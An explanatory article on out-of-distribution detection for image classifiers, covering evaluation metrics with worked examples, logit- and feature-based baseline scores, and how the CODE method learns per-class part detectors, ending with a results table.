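# Out-of-distribution detection using pattern identification

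## Out-of-distribution inputs and how detectors are graded

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the ones a machine-learning model learned from. A classifier trained to tell 200 species of bird apart will output the name of a bird even when given a photograph of a motorcycle, because bird names are its only possible outputs. The user can't tell from the label alone that the input was unsuitable. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*. They trained a network on CUB-200, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and then ran it on Caltech-101, a collection of mixed object pictures that includes motorbikes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe such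 classifiers as failing silently, and they worry about a medical model that returns confident diagnoses for difficult cases a doctor should have seen.

Pattern-based detection learns which visual parts usually accompany each label and checks whether a new image contains them. If an image is classified as a bird but shows no wings, tail or beak, it is probably out-of-distribution. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce its method, CODE.

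### What the classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one raw score per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the largest logit. In a convolutional network, a stack of layers first turns the image into a feature map, a grid of vectors that each mostly describe one region of the image. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. The remaining layers pool the grid into a single vector and compute the logits from it. Pooling discards the locations of parts such as a wing or a wheel, so CODE searches for parts in the feature map before pooling.

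Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same percentages, since only the differences between logits matter. So a probability of 67% means that one label beats the other available labels by a certain margin. It leaves no room for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates: doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 lifts the top probability to 87%. Hendrycks and Gimpel put much of the overconfidence of classifiers down to this fast growth. The top probability still carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, and it is the simplest of the confidence scores in the next section.

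### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper that describes a standard benchmark for the field. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if there are regions that hold almost all of its probability and almost none of the reference distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals and their names.

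Nobody can evaluate such a condition on real photographs, because the probability densities are unknown, so benchmark builders use class labels to decide what counts as OOD. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A picture of an apple counts as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because "apple" is not one of those classes.

Images can depart from the training data in two ways:

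- Semantic shift brings in new kinds of object. The true label is one that had zero probability in training.
- Covariate shift changes the look of known objects. The distribution of images $p(x)$ moves, while the relation between an image and its correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no class for bicycles, and familiar objects seen at night are a covariate shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list causes of covariate shift: a camera that starts to produce blurred images, more fog than the designers planned for, or training data that under-represents situations too dangerous or expensive to record.

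Zhang and colleagues count a blurred image of a dog as ID, so a detector should not reject it, because the image still shows a dog and the classifier ought to recognise it. Xu-Darme and colleagues, however, build one of their tests by blurring, darkening, rotating and adding noise to ID images, and they treat the result as an OOD distribution of known severity. A detector whose score drops on blurred dogs therefore does badly under the first convention and well under the second. The first convention is useful for finding new classes and the second for noticing bad operating conditions, but a single headline number cannot serve both purposes.

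A third convention counts an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not, regardless of where the image came from. Some recent work uses this convention, according to *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023). It turns the task into failure detection, which can change a detector's rank.

Even the semantic boundary is sometimes unclear. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle, that is shown a cat. The cat is OOD by the label rule, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which would make the cat just an unusual animal. When they built their own test set, they also excluded pairs that human labellers cannot reliably tell apart, such as violin and viola. The paper on the bird classifier from the start of this section acknowledges a milder version of the problem. Its ID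 and OOD sets were not strictly exclusive, because Caltech-101 contains some birds as well as motorbikes.

Benchmarks also sort their OOD datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD. In the usual account, which *COOkeD* (2025) follows, near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also look different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other collections of object pictures in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for this approach, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" therefore means little more than that detectors at the time did well on a dataset, and it would be circular to cite the grouping as evidence that distance makes detection easier. Xu-Darme and colleagues object that the scheme gives no way to tell which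 of two OOD datasets is further from the training data.

### Why nobody can draw the boundary in advance

Engineers write down the conditions under which ordinary software may run, and aviation regulators ask for the same for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work as designed, including environment, geography and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains why these conditions are hard to apply to image models. An engineer can write limits on altitude, speed or weather, but it is much harder to say which arrays of pixels satisfy those limits, and developers often turn to learning from examples precisely because they cannot write a full specification. Engineers have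 partly translated such limits for a system that finds the runway during landing. They converted aircraft position into geometric limits on where the runway may appear in the image, and added a list of things the image should contain. This works for one narrow task with known geometry, but a general bird classifier has nothing comparable.

The intended domain, the training distribution and the inputs a model handles correctly are also three different sets. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn the sign from the handful of training images that show it. The model may also fail to recognise a third sign because of the training settings, even though the data were adequate. An OOD detector has a decent chance of flagging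 the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. The third case is more worrying because the input looks entirely ordinary. Dario and colleagues point out that models sometimes succeed on OOD inputs and sometimes fail on ID ones, so OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for catching errors.

Testing is difficult for a similar reason. Images outside a set of bird photographs include motorcycles, X-rays, television static and objects that nobody has built yet. No dataset can represent all of them, as Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers instead use cross-dataset evaluation, in which they hold back some ID images, choose a different dataset to serve as the out-of-distribution images, and measure how well the detector separates the two. The result applies only to that pair of datasets, so a detector that separates birds from motorcycles may do much worse at separating birds from bats.

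### From a trust score to a decision

A detector assigns each image a number, here called a trust score, with low values for suspicious images. It accepts an image as ID if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Raising the threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ID images by mistake. To compare detectors, researchers mostly use measures that don't depend on choosing a single threshold.

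Suppose a detector on the bird classifier gives six images these invented scores.

| Image | True status | Trust score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow, close up | ID | 0.9 |
| Bat in flight | OOD | 0.6 |
| Gull in fog | ID | 0.5 |
| Wren behind leaves | ID | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | OOD | 0.3 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 0.1 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Three ID and three OOD images form nine pairs. The sparrow scores higher than all three OOD images, while the gull and the wren each score higher than the motorcycle and the wall but not the bat. The ID image therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 +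 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only three ID images, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, and the strictest threshold that does this is 0.4, the wren's score. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the bat but rejects the motorcycle and the wall, so FPR95 is one in three, or 33%.

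AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted images that are ID. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector accepts four images, three of them birds, for a precision of 75%. If each OOD image appeared three times, the same detector would accept three birds and three bats, and precision would fall to 50%, while AUROC and FPR95 would not change. Hendrycks and Gimpel include AUPR because it accounts for how common each kind of input is. As a result, AUPR values from test sets with different mixtures of ID and OOD images are not comparable. If 99% of the test images are ID, random scores reach an AUPR of about 99%.

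Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. Yang and colleagues use ID, the convention followed here, and Zhang and colleagues use OOD. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, but it changes FPR95 and AUPR. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the table, catching all three OOD images means flagging every image that scores at or below the bat's 0.6, including the gull and the wren, so FPR95 is 67% instead of 33%.

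### What a detector needs before it can run

Detectors also differ in what their builders must have to hand, and comparisons between them are only fair if this is plain.

A post-hoc detector attaches to a trained classifier without changing its weights. Trained-in detectors build OOD detection into training, through an extra term in the training objective or a special architecture, and some need OOD images during training. Xu-Darme and colleagues set trained-in methods aside because a company that has spent heavily on an accurate model may not want to retrain it.

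Detectors also differ in whether they are tuned on examples of OOD inputs. An OOD-agnostic detector uses only ID data. Others need a validation set of OOD images to choose their settings, which can inflate their scores. Xu-Darme and colleagues discuss one that uses OOD images to fit weights for the different layers of the network. If those images come from the same dataset as the test images, the detector becomes an ordinary two-class classifier that separates birds from that one dataset. Lee and Kang (2026) examine the general problem in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. Testing on held-back images from the OOD dataset shows that the detector has not memorised individual pictures, but a detector that has only learned to recognise the dataset also passes this test. They propose holding back the whole dataset, which is closer to deployment, where OOD inputs come from a source nobody prepared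 for.

CODE is a post-hoc detector that keeps the classifier frozen and learns its pattern detectors from the labelled training images. Xu-Darme and colleagues also present it as OOD-agnostic, which is true with one exception. They used OOD images to choose the weight that balances two terms in the pattern detectors' training objective, by cross-validation on the task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. This exception is probably minor, because it concerns a single number and the chosen value, 1, was the same one the earlier version of the work had used without tuning.

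## Confidence scores and the other baselines

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared CODE with 13 earlier post-hoc detectors. Some compute a trust score from the logits alone. Others measure how far the feature vector from which the network computes its logits lies from the feature vectors of the training images.

### Three scores from the same logits

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. It is the probability of the predicted class. Two later scores skip the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used the largest logit as it stands and named the score MaxLogit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, added up the exponentials of all the logits and took the logarithm. For an image with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

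$$\text{MSP} = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{MaxLogit} = z_{\max}, \qquad \text{energy score} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy is defined with a minus sign, so familiar images have low energy. Liu and colleagues flip the sign to get a confidence score.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (6, 1, 1) and another the logits (2, −3, −3). The top logit leads by 5 in both cases, so MSP is 0.987 for both images and no threshold on it can separate them. MaxLogit is 6 for the first image and 2 for the second, and the energy scores are 6.013 and 2.013. A detector with a threshold of 4 on either MaxLogit or the energy score would accept the first image and flag the second.

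What softmax discards is the overall level of the logits. Taking the logarithm of MSP makes this visible:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{MaxLogit} - \text{energy score}$$

For both images the right-hand side is −0.013. Liu and colleagues point out that both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. The equation also shows that MaxLogit and the energy score nearly coincide when the classifier is confident and differ noticeably only when several classes have similarly high logits.

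The discarded level can be informative. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets (textures and house numbers). So the benefit depends a good deal on the choice of threshold.

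The level of the logits matters more when a classifier has many similar classes. If a clear photograph of a dog could show either of two breeds, and each has a logit of 10, MSP can't exceed 50%, but MaxLogit is still 10. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that classifiers with hundreds of classes often spread probability over similar classes, so MSP flags images as out-of-distribution when they are only hard to label precisely. MaxLogit improved the average AUROC by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, and from 76% to 86% on Places365, a large collection of scenes. The gain on ImageNet was about two points, and MaxLogit did clearly worse than MSP on one kind of synthetic noise.

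Liu and colleagues also claim on theoretical grounds that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. They argue that training pushes up the correct logit on training images, and that this logit dominates the sum. This explains why training images get high energy scores, but it explains much less well why other images should get low ones. The training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit of an image would raise its energy score by 100 and leave the loss unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether unfamiliar images get lower energy scores.

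### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, high confidence far from the data is almost unavoidable. This helps explain why the probabilities are so lopsided for strange inputs, which the missing "none of these" option doesn't explain by itself.

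The proof concerns networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As a factor $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one of them. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The lead of the logit with the highest rate keeps growing, so the probability of its class approaches 100%. With two classes, a logit lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

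The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in the region where the line ends up. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains under this restriction. They scaled up images of random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still got more than 95% confidence on all four datasets. Scaled noise is far from anything a camera would record, and the effect was milder on ordinary unfamiliar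 pictures. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100.

Dividing the logits by a fixed number before the softmax cannot remove the problem, because the top logit's lead over the others outgrows any fixed divisor. If the top logit itself grows along the line, MaxLogit and the energy score also make the input look more familiar the further out it goes.

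Hein and colleagues also proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points. Far from the data, these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. This supports measuring distance to the training data, as several of the detectors below do. As an alternative, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities on noise, which cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. Its mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76%, so lowering a network's confidence far from its training data does little for unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones.

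Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found a cause that applies to ordinary photographs. They looked at the activations in the penultimate layer, which are the entries of the feature vector that the network turns into logits. For ImageNet pictures, the average activation was about the same in every unit of a ResNet-50. Pictures from other datasets produced very high activations in a few units, and these could inflate the logits. Their method, ReAct, caps every activation at a limit $c$ and recomputes the logits:

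$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Sun and colleagues set $c$ so that 90% of activations on ID data fall below it. Capping reduced the energy score's average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58% to 31%, and MSP's from 67% to 58%. It also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a builder can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original activations and only the trust score from the capped ones. A very low cap ruins both classification and OOD detection. Sun and colleagues chose the 90% setting using random noise in place of OOD data, so they did not need images from the test datasets.

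### Why MSP is hard to beat

MSP can work even when its scores are poor probabilities, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. That is far too high as a probability, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, and the AUROC was 95%.

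In the same study, MSP also separated correctly from incorrectly classified CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 93%. It has no settings, so nobody can tune it to the wrong kind of OOD data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as "nontrivial to surpass". Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison supports this for near-OOD datasets, where MSP averaged an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 80.7% for the energy score.

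Ranking images by confidence can fail to separate real pictures from noise. When Hein and colleagues searched for noise images that maximise the confidence of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it gave them essentially 100%. The AUROC fell to 3.5%, far below chance, because the noise scored higher than the real pictures.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an early attempt to improve on MSP with two changes. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature $T$, often as high as 1,000, before the softmax. It also nudges every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. This nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

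The effect of a high temperature follows from a short approximation. When $T$ is large,

$$\text{MSP}_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The score then ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average. In an ordinary softmax the closest rivals dominate the denominator, while at high temperature every class counts about equally. Temperature does not restore the level of the logits, though. The images with logits (6, 1, 1) and (2, −3, −3) remain tied at any $T$, and only the pixel nudge could separate them.

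In one reported test, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet and from 38.9% to 23.4% with a Wide ResNet. The in-distribution data was CIFAR-10 and the OOD data was small ImageNet crops. But Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, so the detector was tuned on images from the same datasets it was tested on. They reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless removed the need for OOD data in the search for $\varepsilon$.

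### Measuring distance from the training data

The feature vector usually contains far more numbers than the logits, and the final layer keeps only what helps to separate the known classes, so an image can have ordinary logits but a very unusual feature vector.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score that later benchmarks abbreviate to MDS. It models the training features of each class as a cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and uses one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The trust score of a feature vector $h$ is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

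$$\text{MDS} = \max_c \; -(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance according to how much the training features vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first direction and only 0.25 in the second. The original method also slightly perturbs the input, as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers using weights fitted on OOD images.

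The model works well only when each class forms a neat cloud. Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of just 55% for MDS on an ImageNet ResNet-50, barely above chance. They attribute this to the 1,000 classes, which make the clouds harder to estimate. MDS reached 85% on textures but only 42% on each of two scene datasets.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does not make this assumption. Its score, KNN, scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from a new image's vector to the $k$-th nearest training vector. A small distance means that at least $k$ training images are similar to the new one, so when $k$ is larger than one, a single odd training image is not enough to give a strange input a small distance. The detector must store features for the training set, but approximate search keeps the lookup fast.

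Scores based on logits and scores based on features can also single out different images as unusual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore combined the two in *ViM*. ViM first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is the residual. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$ and appends the result to the logits as the logit of an extra class, "OOD". It then applies softmax and uses the probability of this class as the score. *In or Out?* (2023) gives $\alpha$ as the sum of the training images' top logits divided by the sum of their residual lengths, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones.

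If the image with logits (6, 1, 1) has an extra logit of 2, the OOD class gets a probability of 1.8%. With the same extra logit, that probability is 50% for the image with logits (2, −3, −3). The OOD probability depends only on the difference between the extra logit and the energy score, so ViM amounts to an energy score with a penalty for unusual features.

The remaining baselines in the CODE comparison are variations on these ideas. DICE removes some connections in the last layer before computing the energy score. KL-Matching compares the vector of class probabilities with the average vector for each class. Gram records the usual range of correlations between feature channels, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient at the last layer.

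### Post-hoc scores since 2024

The strongest recent score is hard to name. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) claimed state-of-the-art results in September 2024. *Prototype-Based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2024) claimed them a month later, after a comparison with 21 post-hoc methods.

Djurisic and colleagues rescale the logits without using any training data, which helps when a company has received a model without its dataset. The scaling factor has to differ between images, since multiplying every image's logits by the same positive number would not change MaxLogit's ranking of the images.

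Ke and colleagues score a whole batch of images together. They average the training features of each class and find the way to "transport" these averages onto the batch's features that covers the least total distance. An image that requires a long transport distance is probably OOD. To catch OOD images close to the training data, they also create artificial outliers by extending a line from each class average through the batch average and beyond it. An image's score therefore depends on the other images in its batch, which makes the method awkward for camera feeds where each frame must be scored on its own.

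*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and all the others. The motivation is that OOD images tend to have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere. For a fixed classifier, LogitGap ranks images in the same order as the high-temperature limit of MSP in the formula above, so it is close to ODIN without the pixel nudge. It also can't distinguish the two example images, since both have a gap of 5. The paper proves an advantage over a softmax score for vision-language models when the temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes.

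*TriScore* (2026) corrects a bias in the energy score. Training may leave some classes with high average logits whatever the image, and the raw energy score mixes this bias with evidence about the image. TriScore estimates each class's average logit on ID data and subtracts it before computing the energy. It then combines the result with two other signals, one from probes of the decision boundary and one from consistency under transformations of the image. The correction takes little compute, but it requires ID statistics that the original energy score didn't need, beyond those for setting a threshold.

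### Neuron patterns and visible parts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy*, use "pattern" to mean the average of the penultimate-layer outputs for a class's training images, rather than an object part such as a wing or a wheel. Their detector stores one pattern per class. Its score, SHE, is based on Hopfield networks, a type of memory model that compares an input with stored vectors. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) summarises SHE as measuring the similarity between a new feature vector and a class average. SHE has no settings to tune and needs only one vector per class, so it is much lighter than KNN.

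In 2021, Hond and colleagues introduced the Fractional Neuron Region Distance (FNRD), which checks each neuron separately. Darryl Hond later co-authored CODE. As Xu-Darme and colleagues describe FNRD, it records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training set, then computes the share of neurons that fall outside their ranges for a new image. If 100 of 2,048 neurons do so, the distance is about 5%. A neuron within its range adds nothing to the distance, even if its value never occurred in training together with the other neurons' values. Dimming an image can even lower its distance, because lower activations tend to stay inside the ranges.

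Neither kind of pattern can be located in the image. SHE computes its averages after pooling has merged all the regions, and an out-of-range neuron may not correspond to any part a person could name. An engineer who asks why FNRD flagged a photograph gets a list of neuron numbers. With CODE, the strongest response comes from a particular region, and the engineer can compare that region with a training image where the same detector responds.

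## How CODE learns patterns and scores an image

CODE takes its pattern detectors from an earlier algorithm, PARTICUL (Part Identification with Confidence measure using Unsupervised Learning). Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022), in *PARTICUL*, aimed to locate the parts of birds and cars without having anyone mark them in the training images. CODE trains a separate set of these detectors for each class and combines their responses into one trust score. Xu-Darme and colleagues published CODE in the workshop proceedings of SAFECOMP 2023, a conference on computer safety.

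### Finding a part without annotations

A detector is a vector $k$ with one number per channel of the feature map, so 2,048 for a ResNet-50. In PARTICUL's notation, it is a $1 \times 1 \times D$ kernel, which is one cell high, one cell wide and $D$ channels deep. Its response to a cell is the dot product of $k$ with the cell's feature vector, which the PARTICUL and CODE papers call a correlation. Training changes only the detectors and keeps the network that computes the feature map frozen. Six detectors add 12,288 weights to the about 25 million in a ResNet-50.

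Nobody tells the algorithm what a wing or a wheel looks like, so it needs some other test of a good detector. PARTICUL's test is that the detector should respond in one small area of every training image and hardly anywhere else. To measure this, it applies softmax across the cells of an image, which turns the correlations into shares that add up to one:

$$P_i(x)_{h,w} = \frac{e^{F_{h,w}(x)\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{h',w'} e^{F_{h',w'}(x)\cdot k_i}}$$

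where $F_{h,w}(x)$ is the feature vector in row $h$ and column $w$ for image $x$, and $k_i$ is detector number $i$. Suppose a detector has a correlation of 10 in one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and 4 in each of the other 48. The peak cell then gets 89% of the total. If the correlation at the peak were 5 instead of 10, its share would be only 5%.

The locality loss adds up the shares in every 3 by 3 window, takes the largest sum, and averages over images and detectors:

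$$\mathcal{L}_l = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \max_{h,w} \big(P_i(x) * u\big)_{h,w}$$

where $m$ is the number of detectors, $n$ is the number of training images and $u$ is a 3 by 3 window of ones. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every detector concentrates its whole response in one window of each image. A detector that responds equally everywhere on a 7 by 7 grid contributes −9/49, or about −0.18.

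The window helps because a part can lie across two cells. If a bird's head spans two neighbouring cells and each gets half of the response, the largest single share is 0.5, but the window sum is still 1. Xu-Darme and colleagues explain that without the window, training would push the detector towards small details that distinguish the two cells, even though both show the same part.

### Keeping the detectors apart

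The locality loss does nothing to stop all the detectors from learning the same part. Xu-Darme and colleagues mention an earlier method that trained each detector independently, produced tens of redundant ones and needed a separate step to filter them out. PARTICUL trains its detectors together and adds a unicity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \max\Big(0,\; \max_{h,w} \sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i(x)_{h,w} - 1\Big)$$

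For each image, the algorithm adds up the detectors' shares in each cell and finds the cell with the largest total. The loss is the amount, if any, by which that total exceeds 1. If two detectors each put 0.9 of their response on the same cell, the total there is 1.8 and the loss is 0.8. If they each put 0.9 on different cells, each has at most 0.1 left for the other's cell, so no total can exceed 1 and the loss is zero.

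Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_l + \lambda \mathcal{L}_u$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the unicity loss. PARTICUL used a weight of 0.2. This small weight can still have a large effect because the unicity loss grows with each detector that responds to the same cell. If six detectors each put 0.9 on one cell, the total is 5.4 and the unicity loss is 4.4. Multiplied by 0.2, the loss is 0.88, which cancels most of the 1 that the detectors can gain from perfect locality.

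To check whether unicity was necessary, Xu-Darme and colleagues trained detectors with and without it on CUB-200 and on Stanford Cars, a collection of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. They measured overlap by taking the highest share that any detector gives to each cell, adding these shares over the image and dividing by the number of detectors, $m$. The result is 1 if the detectors all respond to different places and $1/m$ if they all respond to the same one. Without unicity, every detector trained on birds converged on the bird's head, and the measure fell to about $1/m$. Cars have more varied distinctive parts, so the number of different detectors depended on the random starting weights. With unicity given a weight of 0.2, six detectors trained on birds scored 0.87.

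A high value on this measure shows that the detectors respond in different cells, but not necessarily to different parts. Two neighbouring cells can both lie on the head, and the unicity loss is still zero. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed some apparent redundancy around the head in their bird detectors, and regarded the different locations as a richer description of the bird. CODE raises this loss's weight to 1, but a larger weight makes no difference when the loss is already zero. Xu-Darme and colleagues still note redundant parts in the CODE paper's conclusion.

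The losses also contain no term for the object itself, so if most photographs of one species show it on the same kind of branch, the branch fits the definition of a pattern as well as the beak does. A person has to look at the images to find out what a detector has learned. Xu-Darme and colleagues gave their detectors names such as "leg" only after training.

### Does a weak response mean that the part is missing?

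Both losses use only the shares, and the shares depend only on differences between the cells' correlations. An image with a correlation of 10 at the peak and 4 elsewhere has the same shares as an image with 6 at the peak and 0 elsewhere. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the correlations, as it does with logits. A detector that used only the shares would always find a best place for a wing, even in a picture of a motorcycle.

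PARTICUL's confidence measure restores the level by going back to the correlations before softmax. It takes the largest one in the image:

$$H_i(x) = \max_{h,w}\; F_{h,w}(x)\cdot k_i$$

After training the detectors, the algorithm fits a normal distribution to $H_i$ using its mean and standard deviation over the training images. The confidence for a new image is the share of that distribution below the image's value. For example, an image whose strongest correlation is two standard deviations below the mean has a confidence of about 2%.

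Training never rewards a detector for having a higher maximum correlation on images that contain its part, so an experiment is needed to show that this value indicates whether the part is present. Xu-Darme and colleagues collected 2,080 photographs from CUB-200 that were annotated as not showing the bird's legs. A detector that had learned to detect legs had clearly lower maximum correlations on these photographs than on the training set as a whole. With a confidence threshold of 2%, it found legs at different scales and rejected images without them. Some of the images it accepted had been wrongly annotated as having no visible legs.

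The test supports CODE's central assumption, but it covers only one bird part, and all of the images were photographs of birds. The PARTICUL paper also shows the two distributions without giving a detection rate. The result shows that a detector responds less when its part is hidden, but it gives little evidence of how the detector responds to images without birds. Xu-Darme's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and evaluation metrics for improving trust in machine learning* (2023), similarly describes the measure only as a proxy for the visibility of each part.

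### One set of detectors for each class

PARTICUL was designed for collections in which every image shows the same broad kind of object, such as birds. All birds have a head, so a head detector can learn from every image. In a collection of aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, almost no part appears in every image. In the January 2023 preprint, Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore tried two versions. The "vanilla" version ignores the labels and trains four or six detectors on the whole training set. The class-based version, which became the basis of CODE, trains four or six detectors per class, using only that class's images.

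The table gives the AUROC in percent for both versions on a ResNet-50, averaged over three random initialisations of the detectors.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | 4 vanilla | 6 vanilla | 4 per class | 6 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-101 | CUB-200 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 69.7 |
| Caltech-101 | Stanford Cars | 47.3 | 41.0 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| CUB-200 | Caltech-101 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
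| CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | 97.9 | 99.1 | 94.4 | 97.5 |
| Stanford Cars | Caltech-101 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 94.0 |
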